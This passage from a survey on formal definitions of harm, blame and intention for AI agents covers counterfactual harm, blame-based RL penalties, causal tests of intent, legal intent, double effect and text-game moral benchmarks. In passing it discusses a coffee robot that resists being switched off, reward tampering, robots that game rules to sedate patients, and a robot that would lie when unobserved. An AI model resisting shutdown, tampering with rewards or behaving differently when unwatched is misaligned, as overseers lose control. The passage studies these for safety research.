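given what actually happened. The default action here is no treatment. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped, and the gain in expected utility over the default is always benefit minus harm. If survival is worth 1, that gain is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. A harm-averse agent also subtracts λ times the harm, and prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is above 0.

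This measure is based on the patient's whole outcome. If the patient in the original bedside example values relief at 10 and grogginess at −1, sedation leaves the patient 9 better off than waiting, so neither robot has harmed the patient. Both are still fully blameworthy for the grogginess.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. Suppose Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, averaging $100, and her assistant finds a trade that is certain to add $10 to whatever she gets. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that penalises variance never makes this trade. Depending on the size of the penalty, it scales her investment up, scales it down, or cancels it, which gets her $80. A sufficiently harm-averse agent makes the trade, because Alice would have borne the market's losses anyway.

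The measure can matter in practice. Using a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level reduced the benefit by 2% and the harm by 90%.

They also prove that agents that cannot reason counterfactually cannot reliably avoid needless harm. An action is needlessly harmful if another action does less harm and has at least as high an expected utility. They call an objective factual if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do. For any factual objective, some change in the environment makes a needlessly harmful action optimal, and retraining in the new environment does not help. The theorem requires only that, among the default action and two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others.

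The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics. One action does more harm than another in the first environment and less in the second. A factual objective scores the actions the same way in both, so it must permit the wrong choice in one of them.

The theorem does not show that a robot is likely to meet such an environment. The proof also shows that the proposed remedy is limited. Since the statistics are identical, an agent that reasons counterfactually cannot learn from them which environment it is in, and it avoids the harm only if somebody gives it the right causal model. For an agent without that model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm that the statistics allow. This is 20% for both treatments, the share of treated patients who die, so a robot that followed the suggestion would again be indifferent between the treatments.

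### Doing, allowing and the choice of baseline

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On this view, poisoning someone is worse than failing to fetch the antidote, even if death is equally certain. A measure of counterfactual harm does not represent this distinction separately, but its default action can partly capture it.

Richens and colleagues describe a bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated. The default is no treatment, so the bystander does no harm, whatever happens to the patient. For a doctor who should have given treatment 1 but gave nothing, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of such patients, so the expected harm is 0.3. The two results differ only because the doctor had a duty to treat. The designer of a robot therefore has to decide what it owes its patients before calculating harm.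 For example, a robot that withholds a painkiller harms the patient if giving it is the default, and otherwise only fails to help.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves them below the default utility and the event, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of their getting this outcome rather than a better one. The paper discusses a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, the waiter can expect a tip, so the default includes one and the diner harms the waiter. In much of Europe, the default doesn't include a tip, so the diner merely fails to benefit the waiter.

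They object that a default action can hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did what the default required and so counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that one should compare the drug with no drug to find out whether the drug itself is harmful.

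They object in turn that Beckers and colleagues count too much as harm, because any better alternative is enough to establish it. In the example with the two treatments, if survival is the default utility, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients although it never kills anyone, because four-fifths of the 20% who die after it would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, because four-fifths of those it kills would have lived with treatment 1. The two treatments therefore no longer differ in the way Richens and colleagues wanted to capture, unless the model offers only one of them and the option of no treatment.

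In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, the verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes. A self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its passenger, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer can avoid that verdict by leaving the alert out of the model.

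Intention also affects the choice of measure. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob so that Eve cannot torture him to death. Alice seems to harm Bob only in the first case. To get this result, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second. They justify including it by Alice's reason for shooting, which is not in the causal model.

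### Putting harm and blame into training

To train a harm-averse agent, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the reward at each step. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies a similar idea to records of past treatment. It penalises the harm rate, the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen treatment than under a reference treatment.

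To estimate this rate, they have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, which cannot be determined from any data. Suppose a treatment is better than the reference by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24% if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but about 1% if the correlation is 0.9.

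Li and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records. With an assumed correlation of 0, they estimated:

| Policy | Outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Trained with a penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Trained with a penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

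The penalty reduced harm considerably, with a moderate loss in performance. The reference treatment has a harm rate of zero by definition, so the penalty also pushes the agent towards that treatment, whether or not it is good. Li and colleagues repeated the test with correlations of 0.5 and 1. They report a harm rate of 26.8% for the unpenalised policy each time, even though their formula makes the rate depend on the correlation, so the test is little help in judging how much the assumed correlation matters.

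In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) trains an agent to avoid being an actual cause of harm. In his toy dilemma, Albert can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an easier, unsafe site for 20. If the forest burns down, he gets −100. His campfire will burn it down if he camps at the unsafe site, but a pyromaniac will eventually burn it down even if he camps at the safe one. Albert ends with −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he does not, so an ordinary agent learns to camp at the unsafe site and burn down the forest.

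Herlau replaces the −100 with a penalty that depends on blame. The designer supplies a small causal model with variables for Albert's choice, the pyromaniac's act and the fire, and specifies how the agent's states set their values. If the forest burns, the program finds all the actual causes of the fire. For each cause it calculates

blame = 1 − (expected steps until the cause occurs) / (the longest delay the agent could have achieved).

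If a campfire that Albert could have delayed for ten steps is now one step away, his blame is 0.9. The final penalty is −100 times the highest blame among the causes. The agent learns the delays by trial and error while it learns its policy. Its blame for an early bad act remains even if it acts well later, unless it returns to a state where the danger is remote again.

The trained agent assigned itself a blame of 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. With these figures, camping safely is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, and camping unsafely is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9. In tests, the agent camped safely and averaged −90.0 on the original rewards, compared with −80.0 for the ordinary agent.

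Herlau's principle is that an agent is to blame for the outcomes of events it causes and not for others, but his formula also assigns blame for failing to delay an event. Suppose Albert could call the police, which would delay the pyromaniac from step 10 to step 100. If he stays silent, his blame for the pyromaniac's act is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9, almost as much as for lighting the fire himself. The method therefore blurs the line between doing and allowing harm. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that burns the forest for pleasure from one that only wants an easy campsite, so Herlau suggests adding intention in future work.

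### Several agents

When several agents are involved, actual causation can link one agent to a harm that another carried out. In the earlier example of joint norm avoidance, one robot withholds a painkiller and another then has permission to sedate the patient. If the first robot had given the painkiller, the second would not have sedated the patient, so withholding it is an actual cause of the sedation.

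The Halpern–Pearl definition can misidentify causes when agents react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a known example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only after seeing the antidote go in, then adds the poison, and the victim lives. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

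Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add variables for the information on which each agent bases its decisions. They tested existing definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In a version with 12 actions per game, the Halpern–Pearl definition misjudged at least two actions by their standard in most games. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% in total under one method of dividing responsibility and up to 112% under another. Their methods also prevent an agent from reducing its share of responsibility by taking more actions that would all have to change for the outcome to be different.

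Finding the actual causes can take a lot of computation, because there are many combinations of actions to check. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a form of tree search to find the causes.

### What the designer must supply

A designer who wants a robot to avoid causing harm has to provide equations for how its acts affect people, and decide what stays the same when imagining a different act. The designer also has to choose the baseline, the list of alternatives and the probabilities the robot should have had, and decide whether to use a model of the actual world or the robot's beliefs about it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model, so a robot with mistaken beliefs could injure people without causing harm under that definition.

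When the causal model is unknown, one can calculate the range of answers across all models that fit. Lally and colleagues give formulas for this range that can be computed quickly enough for large MDPs, and use them to find policies with the best worst-case performance. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

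The range is often too wide to be useful. In the breathing case, the probability that the patient would have breathed well without the sedative could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues narrow such ranges with further assumptions, such as counterfactual stability, under which a different act would have led to a different outcome only if it raises the probability of that outcome by a larger factor than it raises the probability of what actually happened. Patients have the same 50% chance of breathing well whether the robot waits or sedates them, so stability implies that this patient would have struggled anyway. This agrees with model 1, in which the robot did not cause the harm, but the conclusion comes from the assumption and not from any new evidence about the patient.

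## Defining which outcomes an agent intends

The two care robots cause the same relief, quiet and grogginess, so measures of blame and harm do not distinguish them. The robots differ in which of these outcomes they act to bring about, and a causal model can represent that difference if it also includes each robot's rewards.

We can test whether an agent intended an outcome by imagining that it will happen whatever the agent does. If another action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. For example, if Anna mows her lawn only to wake the couple across the road, and a passing train is going to wake them anyway, she can stay in bed, so she intended to wake them. If she mows only because she wants a tidy lawn, she still has to mow, so she didn't intend to wake them.

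Sedating scores 8 for both robots, which is 10 for relief (robot A) or quiet (robot B), minus 1 for the act and 1 for grogginess. Waiting normally scores 0, but its score changes if one of the outcomes happens anyway:

| What happens anyway | Robot A's score for waiting | Robot B's score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 |
| Grogginess | −1 | −1 |

Waiting is as good as sedating only if it scores at least 8. Robot A therefore intends relief, robot B intends quiet, and neither intends grogginess.

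In these figures, relief and quiet are separate effects of the drug. If the patient is calling out because of the pain, relief itself brings quiet. Guaranteeing relief then also guarantees quiet, so waiting scores 10 for robot B, and B intends relief as a means to quiet. Robot A's results stay the same, because it gains nothing from a patient who falls silent but is still in pain. Both robots now intend relief, but only B also intends quiet. The test can therefore identify the earlier robot that selected the goal "relief" for the sake of quiet, provided the tester knows that robot's rewards and has the right causal model.

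### The smallest set of outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this test into a definition. Their agent has a utility for every way things could turn out, and a probability for each causal model and set of circumstances it considers possible. Suppose that it does a, and let REF(a) be the set of other actions with which we compare a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

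1. Some action in REF(a) has at least as high an expected utility as a, if the variables in O′ keep the values that a would have given them.
2. No smaller part of O′ is enough to make this true.

The second condition excludes side effects. If relief and grogginess both happen anyway, waiting gives robot A 10 − 1 = 9, which is better than 8. But relief alone is enough to make waiting better, so grogginess is not in the smallest set.

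The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. Suppose robot C gains 5 from relief and 5 from quiet, again as separate effects of the drug. If only one of them happens anyway, waiting scores 5 and C still sedates. If both happen anyway, waiting scores 10. The smallest set contains both, so C intends both.

The choice of reference actions can change which outcomes an agent is said to intend. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist, Daniel, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Program 1 supports five schools and four clinics, program 2 supports two schools and five clinics, and running either program costs 1. Daniel chooses program 1, which is worth 8 to him, over program 2, which is worth 6.

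Daniel would switch to program 2 if five schools were going to get support anyway, because it would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. He would not switch if four clinics were guaranteed support instead, since program 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. With program 2 among the reference actions, he therefore intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. If the only reference action is doing nothing, he intends to support both. Doing nothing is worth 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed and 9 with both, so he would switch to it only if both were guaranteed.

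So far, the definition identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values the agent intends them to take. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require that an intended outcome be possible and that no other possible outcome have a higher expected utility. By this definition, the surgeon intends the patient to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people often say "hopes" instead of "intends" when success is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

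### Outcomes the agent can influence

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic test but replaces this last step. In its first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the loss of the car.

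They use another example to explain why they reject the rule that an intended outcome must be the best possible one. A program recommends videos and scores 1 whenever the user watches. Half of the users want comedy and half want drama, but everybody watches addictive videos, so the program recommends those. Always recommending comedy would score 0.5 on average. If the drama lovers were going to watch anyway, always recommending comedy would also score 1, so the program intends the drama lovers to watch. By the same reasoning, a comparison with always recommending drama shows that the program intends the comedy lovers to watch.

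Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score. The program cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the program still intends this outcome because it is the best one possible, and does not intend the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce.

To avoid this, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in certain circumstances. An agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y in circumstances W if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

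E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y guaranteed in W],

and no smaller Y or W is enough. "Guaranteed" means that Y has the values it would have had under π. Sleeping users drop out of W because they stay asleep under every policy, so guaranteeing the outcome for them changes nothing. Likewise, on a night when the patient's pain would have faded by itself, robot A sedates the patient but does not intentionally cause the relief.

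Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The agent's model matters because it can be wrong. In a well-known example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death in this way.

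The converse of the theorem is false. When Suzy breaks the bottle, her throw is an actual cause of the break even though Billy would have broken it otherwise. But if she knows about Billy, she knows that the bottle will break whatever she does, so under the definition she does not intentionally cause it to break. This sounds wrong. Perhaps Suzy wants to be the one who breaks it, but representing that would need a separate variable.

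### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is an outcome an agent pursues as a means to something else. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, to work the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot could skip any of these steps that were going to happen anyway. Safety researchers worry about such goals because a robot can come to resist being switched off without anyone rewarding it for doing so.

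*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event increases the agent's reward. The paper uses this definition to study agents that might interfere with the program that calculates their reward.

A diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects can help find such goals. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Bob's decision affects Alice's car, but the car does not affect Bob's utility, so he cannot intend to destroy it. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of equations and probabilities. The same criterion applies to "instrumental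 control incentives", a formal version of instrumental goals.

The diagram can only rule out intentions. Grogginess lies on a path from the care robots' decision to their utility, because it lowers that utility by 1, yet neither robot intends it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about instrumental goals. The criterion is therefore most useful for preventing intentions. If quiet has no effect on the robot's reward, directly or indirectly, the robot cannot intend it.

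### What the law requires

An obvious objection is that a robot has no mind and so cannot intend anything. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply been a report on someone's inner mental state. They describe it as a tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and say that courts routinely infer or impute it.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on English and American law to list twelve requirements for a definition:

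| Requirement | Meaning or example |
|---|---|
| Awareness | The agent is aware of the result, or could be |
| Freedom | The agent could have acted otherwise |
| Performance | Nobody intends to win the lottery without buying a ticket |
| Causal link | A football fan with no influence on the match cannot intend a win |
| Foresight | The agent foresees that its action can cause the result |
| No need for likelihood | An assassin who shoots from very far away still intends to kill |
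| Means and ends | Someone who bribes a mayor to expose corruption intends to corrupt the mayor |
| Side effects | The agent can "obliquely" intend a side effect that is almost certain |
| Commitment | Intending the result of a future action requires commitment to that action |
| Subjectivity | The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresaw |
| Timing | What counts is the agent's intention when it acted |
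| Independence from success | A failed attempt can be intentional |

Ward and colleagues' definition satisfies several of these requirements, but it deliberately covers only direct intent, acting for the sake of the result. The law also recognises oblique intent. In the standard example, the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, and under the definitions above he does not intend their deaths. An English jury can still find that he intended to kill if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he knew this. The US Model Penal Code distinguishes the two, calling direct intent acting "purposely" and oblique intent acting "knowingly".

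*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect is likely enough to pass some threshold, given either the action alone or the action and the intended result. Under the second condition, the owner obliquely intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will probably live but are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

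Applied to the care robots, with relief and quiet as separate effects, this gives:

| | Relief | Quiet | Grogginess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | direct | oblique | oblique |
| Robot B | oblique | direct | oblique |

A rule that accepts either kind of intent again treats the two robots alike. This is reasonable for grogginess, since an agent should not be able to excuse a harm that was certain to happen by pointing to its real purpose. But the rule does not help distinguish a robot that sedates patients to relieve them from one that does so to silence them.

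Ashton's own definition of direct intent has a similar problem. An agent directly intends a result if it has a choice, foresees the result, and either aims at the result or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the last condition as a description of how courts infer a person's aim from the evidence. But waiting is less likely than sedating to cause grogginess, so both robots would directly intend the grogginess, and the plane's owner would directly intend the deaths. The condition seems better suited to cases where nobody knows the agent's aim.

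A model-free learner does not predict outcomes, so what it foresees is also unclear. Ashton argues that such agents still plan implicitly, because their stored values reflect later rewards. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares them to people thinking quickly and automatically. It warns that refusing to identify intent in algorithms would make some laws unenforceable.

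### Trolleys and double effect

In the trolley problem, suppose that each death counts as −1 and pulling the lever counts as −0.1. Pulling the lever kills one man and is worth −1.1, while doing nothing kills five people and is worth −5. If the one man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6, and an agent that pulls the lever would still pull it, so it does not intend his death. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, and the agent would not pull the lever, so it intends their survival.

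In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the trolley were going to hit him anyway, it would stop, and doing nothing would be worth −1. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit him. But if he were going to die anyway without being hit, the trolley would still kill the five, and doing nothing would be worth −6. The agent therefore doesn't intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion.

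With a definition of intention, a designer can turn the doctrine of double effect into a procedure. The agent discards any plan in which it would intend a harm, then checks that the good effects of each remaining plan outweigh its harmful side effects. This procedure permits diverting the trolley in the ordinary case. In the loop case, it forbids diverting the trolley if being hit counts as a harm, but permits it if only death counts. The old objection that some harms are too closely tied to the means to count as side effects still applies.

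A designer can also state the doctrine in words. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes it in a constitution for a "deontological agent". One article forbids intending harm as a means or an end, but harm foreseen as a side effect may be permissible. The agent then has to work out for itself which harms it intends.

Robot B does not clearly violate the doctrine in the original bedside example. The only harm is grogginess, which B does not intend, and a quiet ward may be a good end if other patients are trying to sleep. Another article of the same constitution forbids using a person merely as a means to other people's welfare, which seems closer to what is wrong with B.

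The doctrine condemns the robot that withheld a painkiller so that the rule "sedate only patients in pain" would let it sedate a singing patient. Withholding the painkiller and then sedating the patient scored 8, while giving the painkiller scored 0. If the patient were going to be in pain anyway, the robot could give the painkiller, sedate the patient and still score 8. The robot therefore intends the pain as a means of quieting the patient.

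A second robot withholds the painkiller because it would react dangerously with another drug. If this robot loses 10 points for the pain and 30 for the reaction, withholding the painkiller scores −10 and giving it scores −30. If the patient were going to be in pain anyway, withholding would still score −10 and giving would score −40. The robot would still withhold the painkiller, so it does not intend the pain. The test therefore distinguishes two robots that the remedies for norm avoidance could treat alike.

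### Predicting human judgements

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that people's moral judgements can change dramatically depending on whether an agent intended the good or the bad effects of an action. In their example, someone raises her hand and hits a person who has just stood up. People may blame her more if she meant to hit the person than if she only wanted to answer a question.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested how well a formal model predicts such judgements. Their definition of intention is related to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later one, but it depends on whether the agent's best plan would change if outcomes were removed from the decision problem rather than guaranteed.

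The model represents an observer who does not know what the agent wants. The observer considers many possible desires, works out what an agent with each desire would do, and keeps the desires that fit the agent's action. For example, someone who diverts a trolley from one stranger onto five probably wants people to die. The model predicts whether people will find the action permissible by combining the probability that the agent intended harm (weighted 0.8) with the number of lives saved minus the number lost (weighted 0.2).

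In the experiment, 100 people read 11 versions of the trolley problem, with different numbers of strangers, or the agent's brother, on the two tracks. The published results cover only the cases in which the agent, Hank, threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to save the people on the main track. In every version, they were more likely to think he acted to save than to kill. With five adjustable parameters, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' answers. With three, the correlation was 0.95.

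The fit is close, but it is weak evidence for the distinction between means and side effects, because all 11 versions used the ordinary side track, where nobody's death is needed to save anyone. The result mainly supports the model's account of how people infer desires from who lives and who dies. On the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note only that the model agrees with an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible there.

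They also describe a case with two switches. The first diverts the trolley from one person towards five, and the second then sends it down an empty track. They expect people to approve of throwing the first switch only if the agent intends to throw the second, but did not test this. If they are right, one has to assess intentions over a whole plan, which is a reason to apply the definition to policies, as Ward and colleagues do.

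### Choosing the variables and the alternatives

The conclusion about the loop track depends on using separate variables for whether the man is hit and whether he dies. If one variable covers both, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this simpler model is appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

A missing variable can also hide an intention. Robot C gains 5 from relief and 5 from quiet. Suppose now that relief brings quiet. If relief happens anyway, waiting scores 10, so relief alone is enough. If only quiet happens anyway, waiting scores 5. C therefore intends relief but not quiet, although half of its gain comes from quiet. An auditor looking for robots that sedate for quiet would miss C.

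Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the same problem with a student who studies because she values both good grades and the job they will bring. Under their definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job. They solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that comes from the grades. The accomplishment and the job then form a smallest set, so she intends to get the job as well. For robot C, the modeller could add a variable for the patient's comfort. Ward and colleagues also require a smallest set, so their definition has the same problem.

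The choice of reference actions can reveal an intention as well as hide one. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save George, or he can save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, his shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. He saves George, which is worth 9, because saving the other two is worth only 8.5. If doing nothing is the only reference action, he intends only to save George. But if saving Tom and Jim is also a reference action, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because saving the two men would be worth 19 if his shoes were safe anyway.

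Comparing an action with every alternative can produce a stranger result. Suppose robot A can sedate the patient with either of two identical syringes, each worth 8, and it picks the left one. The right one is just as good even if no outcome is guaranteed, so the smallest set is empty and A intends nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with the default or with what society considers the moral choice. As with measures of harm, the result then depends on a judgement about what the agent should have done.

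The test also requires utilities for strange situations. Ashton asks whether the plane's owner should get the utility of an insurance payment in a world where the insurer pays but no plane has exploded. The test of robot A requires a score for a patient whose pain has gone without treatment. A trained network may never have been trained on such a case, so its score may mean very little.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the algorithm's design, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This may be easier to establish, but it would miss a goal that nobody designed and the agent picked up in training.

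### Motive and duty

Some motives are further ends, and the definitions cover these. If Anna mows the lawn to get a place in her neighbour's will, she intends the inheritance, because she would stay in bed if she were going to get it anyway. The tidy lawn is a means to it. By the same test, a robot that relieves patients only to earn praise from the nurses intends the praise.

Applying Kant's ethics requires knowing which outcomes an agent intends, because it judges the agent's maxim. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) represents a maxim as an act done for an end. In one example, Karli plans to murder another candidate to get a job and keep it. If everyone with her aim did the same, murder would no longer make anyone's job secure, so she cannot consistently will that everybody act on her maxim. The two care robots perform the same act on different maxims, and the test for intention identifies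 the end in each.

The shopkeeper in Kant's *Groundwork* is a harder case. He charges every customer a fair price, either to protect his business or because it is his duty. Suppose cheating a customer would gain him 2. If he is prudent, he values his reputation at 5 and would lose it by cheating, so honesty is worth 5 and cheating is worth 2. If his reputation were safe either way, cheating would be worth 7 and honesty still 5, so he would cheat. The prudent shopkeeper therefore intends to protect his reputation.

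If the shopkeeper is dutiful, the 5 comes from acting honestly. Cheating is worth 2 whatever happens to his reputation, and even if somebody is going to refund the customer, since he would still refuse to cheat. No guaranteed outcome makes cheating as good as honesty, so under these definitions he intends no outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separately define intending an action, which requires only that the agent had an alternative and that none was better. The dutiful and prudent shopkeepers both intend to act honestly in this sense, so this definition does not distinguish them.

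In the diagram, an arrow runs from the dutiful shopkeeper's decision to his utility without passing through an outcome. A designer who gives a robot a reward of −10 for every lie creates the same arrow. The definitions therefore do not distinguish a robot with something like a sense of duty from one that merely has a penalty attached to an act.

The designer could instead model the penalty as an event, such as a supervisor recording the lie. The robot would then intend to avoid the record, and it would lie for a small gain if it were sure that the supervisor would record nothing, or would record a lie whatever the robot said. To find out which model fits a trained robot, somebody has to test how it behaves when the penalty is no longer in force.

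### Agents with written intentions

Some agents represent their intentions explicitly, so nobody has to infer them. A belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as separate items in its program. The design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated an intention as a commitment to a plan. Intentions have to be consistent with each other, although desires can conflict. For example, someone in London can want to fly to both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow but cannot intend to do both.

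A belief-desire-intention (BDI) care robot might store the belief that the patient in bed 3 is in pain, the desires to relieve pain and to finish its round, and the intention to sedate the patient to relieve the pain. An inspector could read these directly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it straightforward to determine whether such an agent acted with a given intention. Agents trained by machine learning do not contain explicit intentions. Ward and colleagues also say that BDI frameworks usually leave intention undefined and are hard to combine with statistical learning.

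Many logics of intention wrongly imply that an agent that intends something also intends whatever necessarily follows from it. If the logic treats grogginess as an unavoidable result of sedation, a robot that intends to sedate the patient also intends the grogginess. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls this "the problem of side-effects". The causal test avoids this problem because the robot would have no reason to stop sedating the patient if the grogginess were guaranteed anyway.

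To learn what a robot intends from its stored goal, an inspector also needs to know why the program selected that goal. If the programmer wrote the rule "when a patient is in pain, adopt the goal of relieving it", the inspector can see why the robot has that goal. If a trained network chooses between the robot's desires, the stored goal may be "relieve pain" while the network selects it because relieved patients are quiet. The inspector then has to apply the causal test to the network.

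## Training agents with moral labels and moral rewards

Norms, causal models and tests for intention all require a detailed description of the agent's world. This is hard to write for an agent that acts by writing sentences, because it can do so many different things. Some researchers have instead labelled thousands of acts as good or bad and trained agents on the labels. Others calculate a reward from a formula based on a moral theory.

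### Text games with moral labels

In a text adventure, the game describes a scene and the player types a command such as "take lamp". *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 Infocom text adventures into a test of moral behaviour called the Jiminy Cricket suite. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. The games' own scores are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs are immoral by these labels.

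Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated 3, theft 2 and lying 1. A label marks one aspect of an act even if something else outweighs it, so stealing medicine to save a life could get one label for the theft and another for the rescue.

Intention affects the label only when an act fails. If the player tries to steal something and fails, the degree drops from 2 to 1. If the theft succeeds, the label is the same whatever the player's purpose. The care robot that sedates a patient to give relief and the one that does it to keep things quiet would therefore get the same label.

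The labels are also attached to lines of code, so they don't reflect most of what happened earlier in the game. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) points out that they don't account for how the world has changed by the time the player reaches a scene. Crowdworkers read 210 of the labelled situations, each with the 15 turns before it, and judged 81% of the situations morally significant.

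MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has more detailed labels. It contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give the definitions, which come to this:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Power | physical and economic impact, social influence, and influence on well-being |
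| Disutility | a loss of well-being for other characters |
| Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm | harm that the player causes |
| Intending harm | a plan or wish to harm others, marked only if the harm has not occurred |
| Deception | lying, misleading, impersonation, cheating |
| Manipulation | controlling or coercing others for personal gain |
| Promises | breaking a promise, contract or commitment |
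| Stealing, trespassing, spying, vandalism, unfairness, other | further kinds of wrongdoing |

Two of these labels, manipulation and deception, depend on the player's state of mind even when the act succeeds. Manipulation includes the motive of personal gain, and people do not usually call an honest mistake deception. But "intending harm" applies only until the harm happens. A player who plans a murder gets this label, while a player who commits one gets "killing", the same label as a player who kills someone by accident. An agent trained on these labels cannot learn that murder is worse than accidental killing.

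### Making an agent act on the labels

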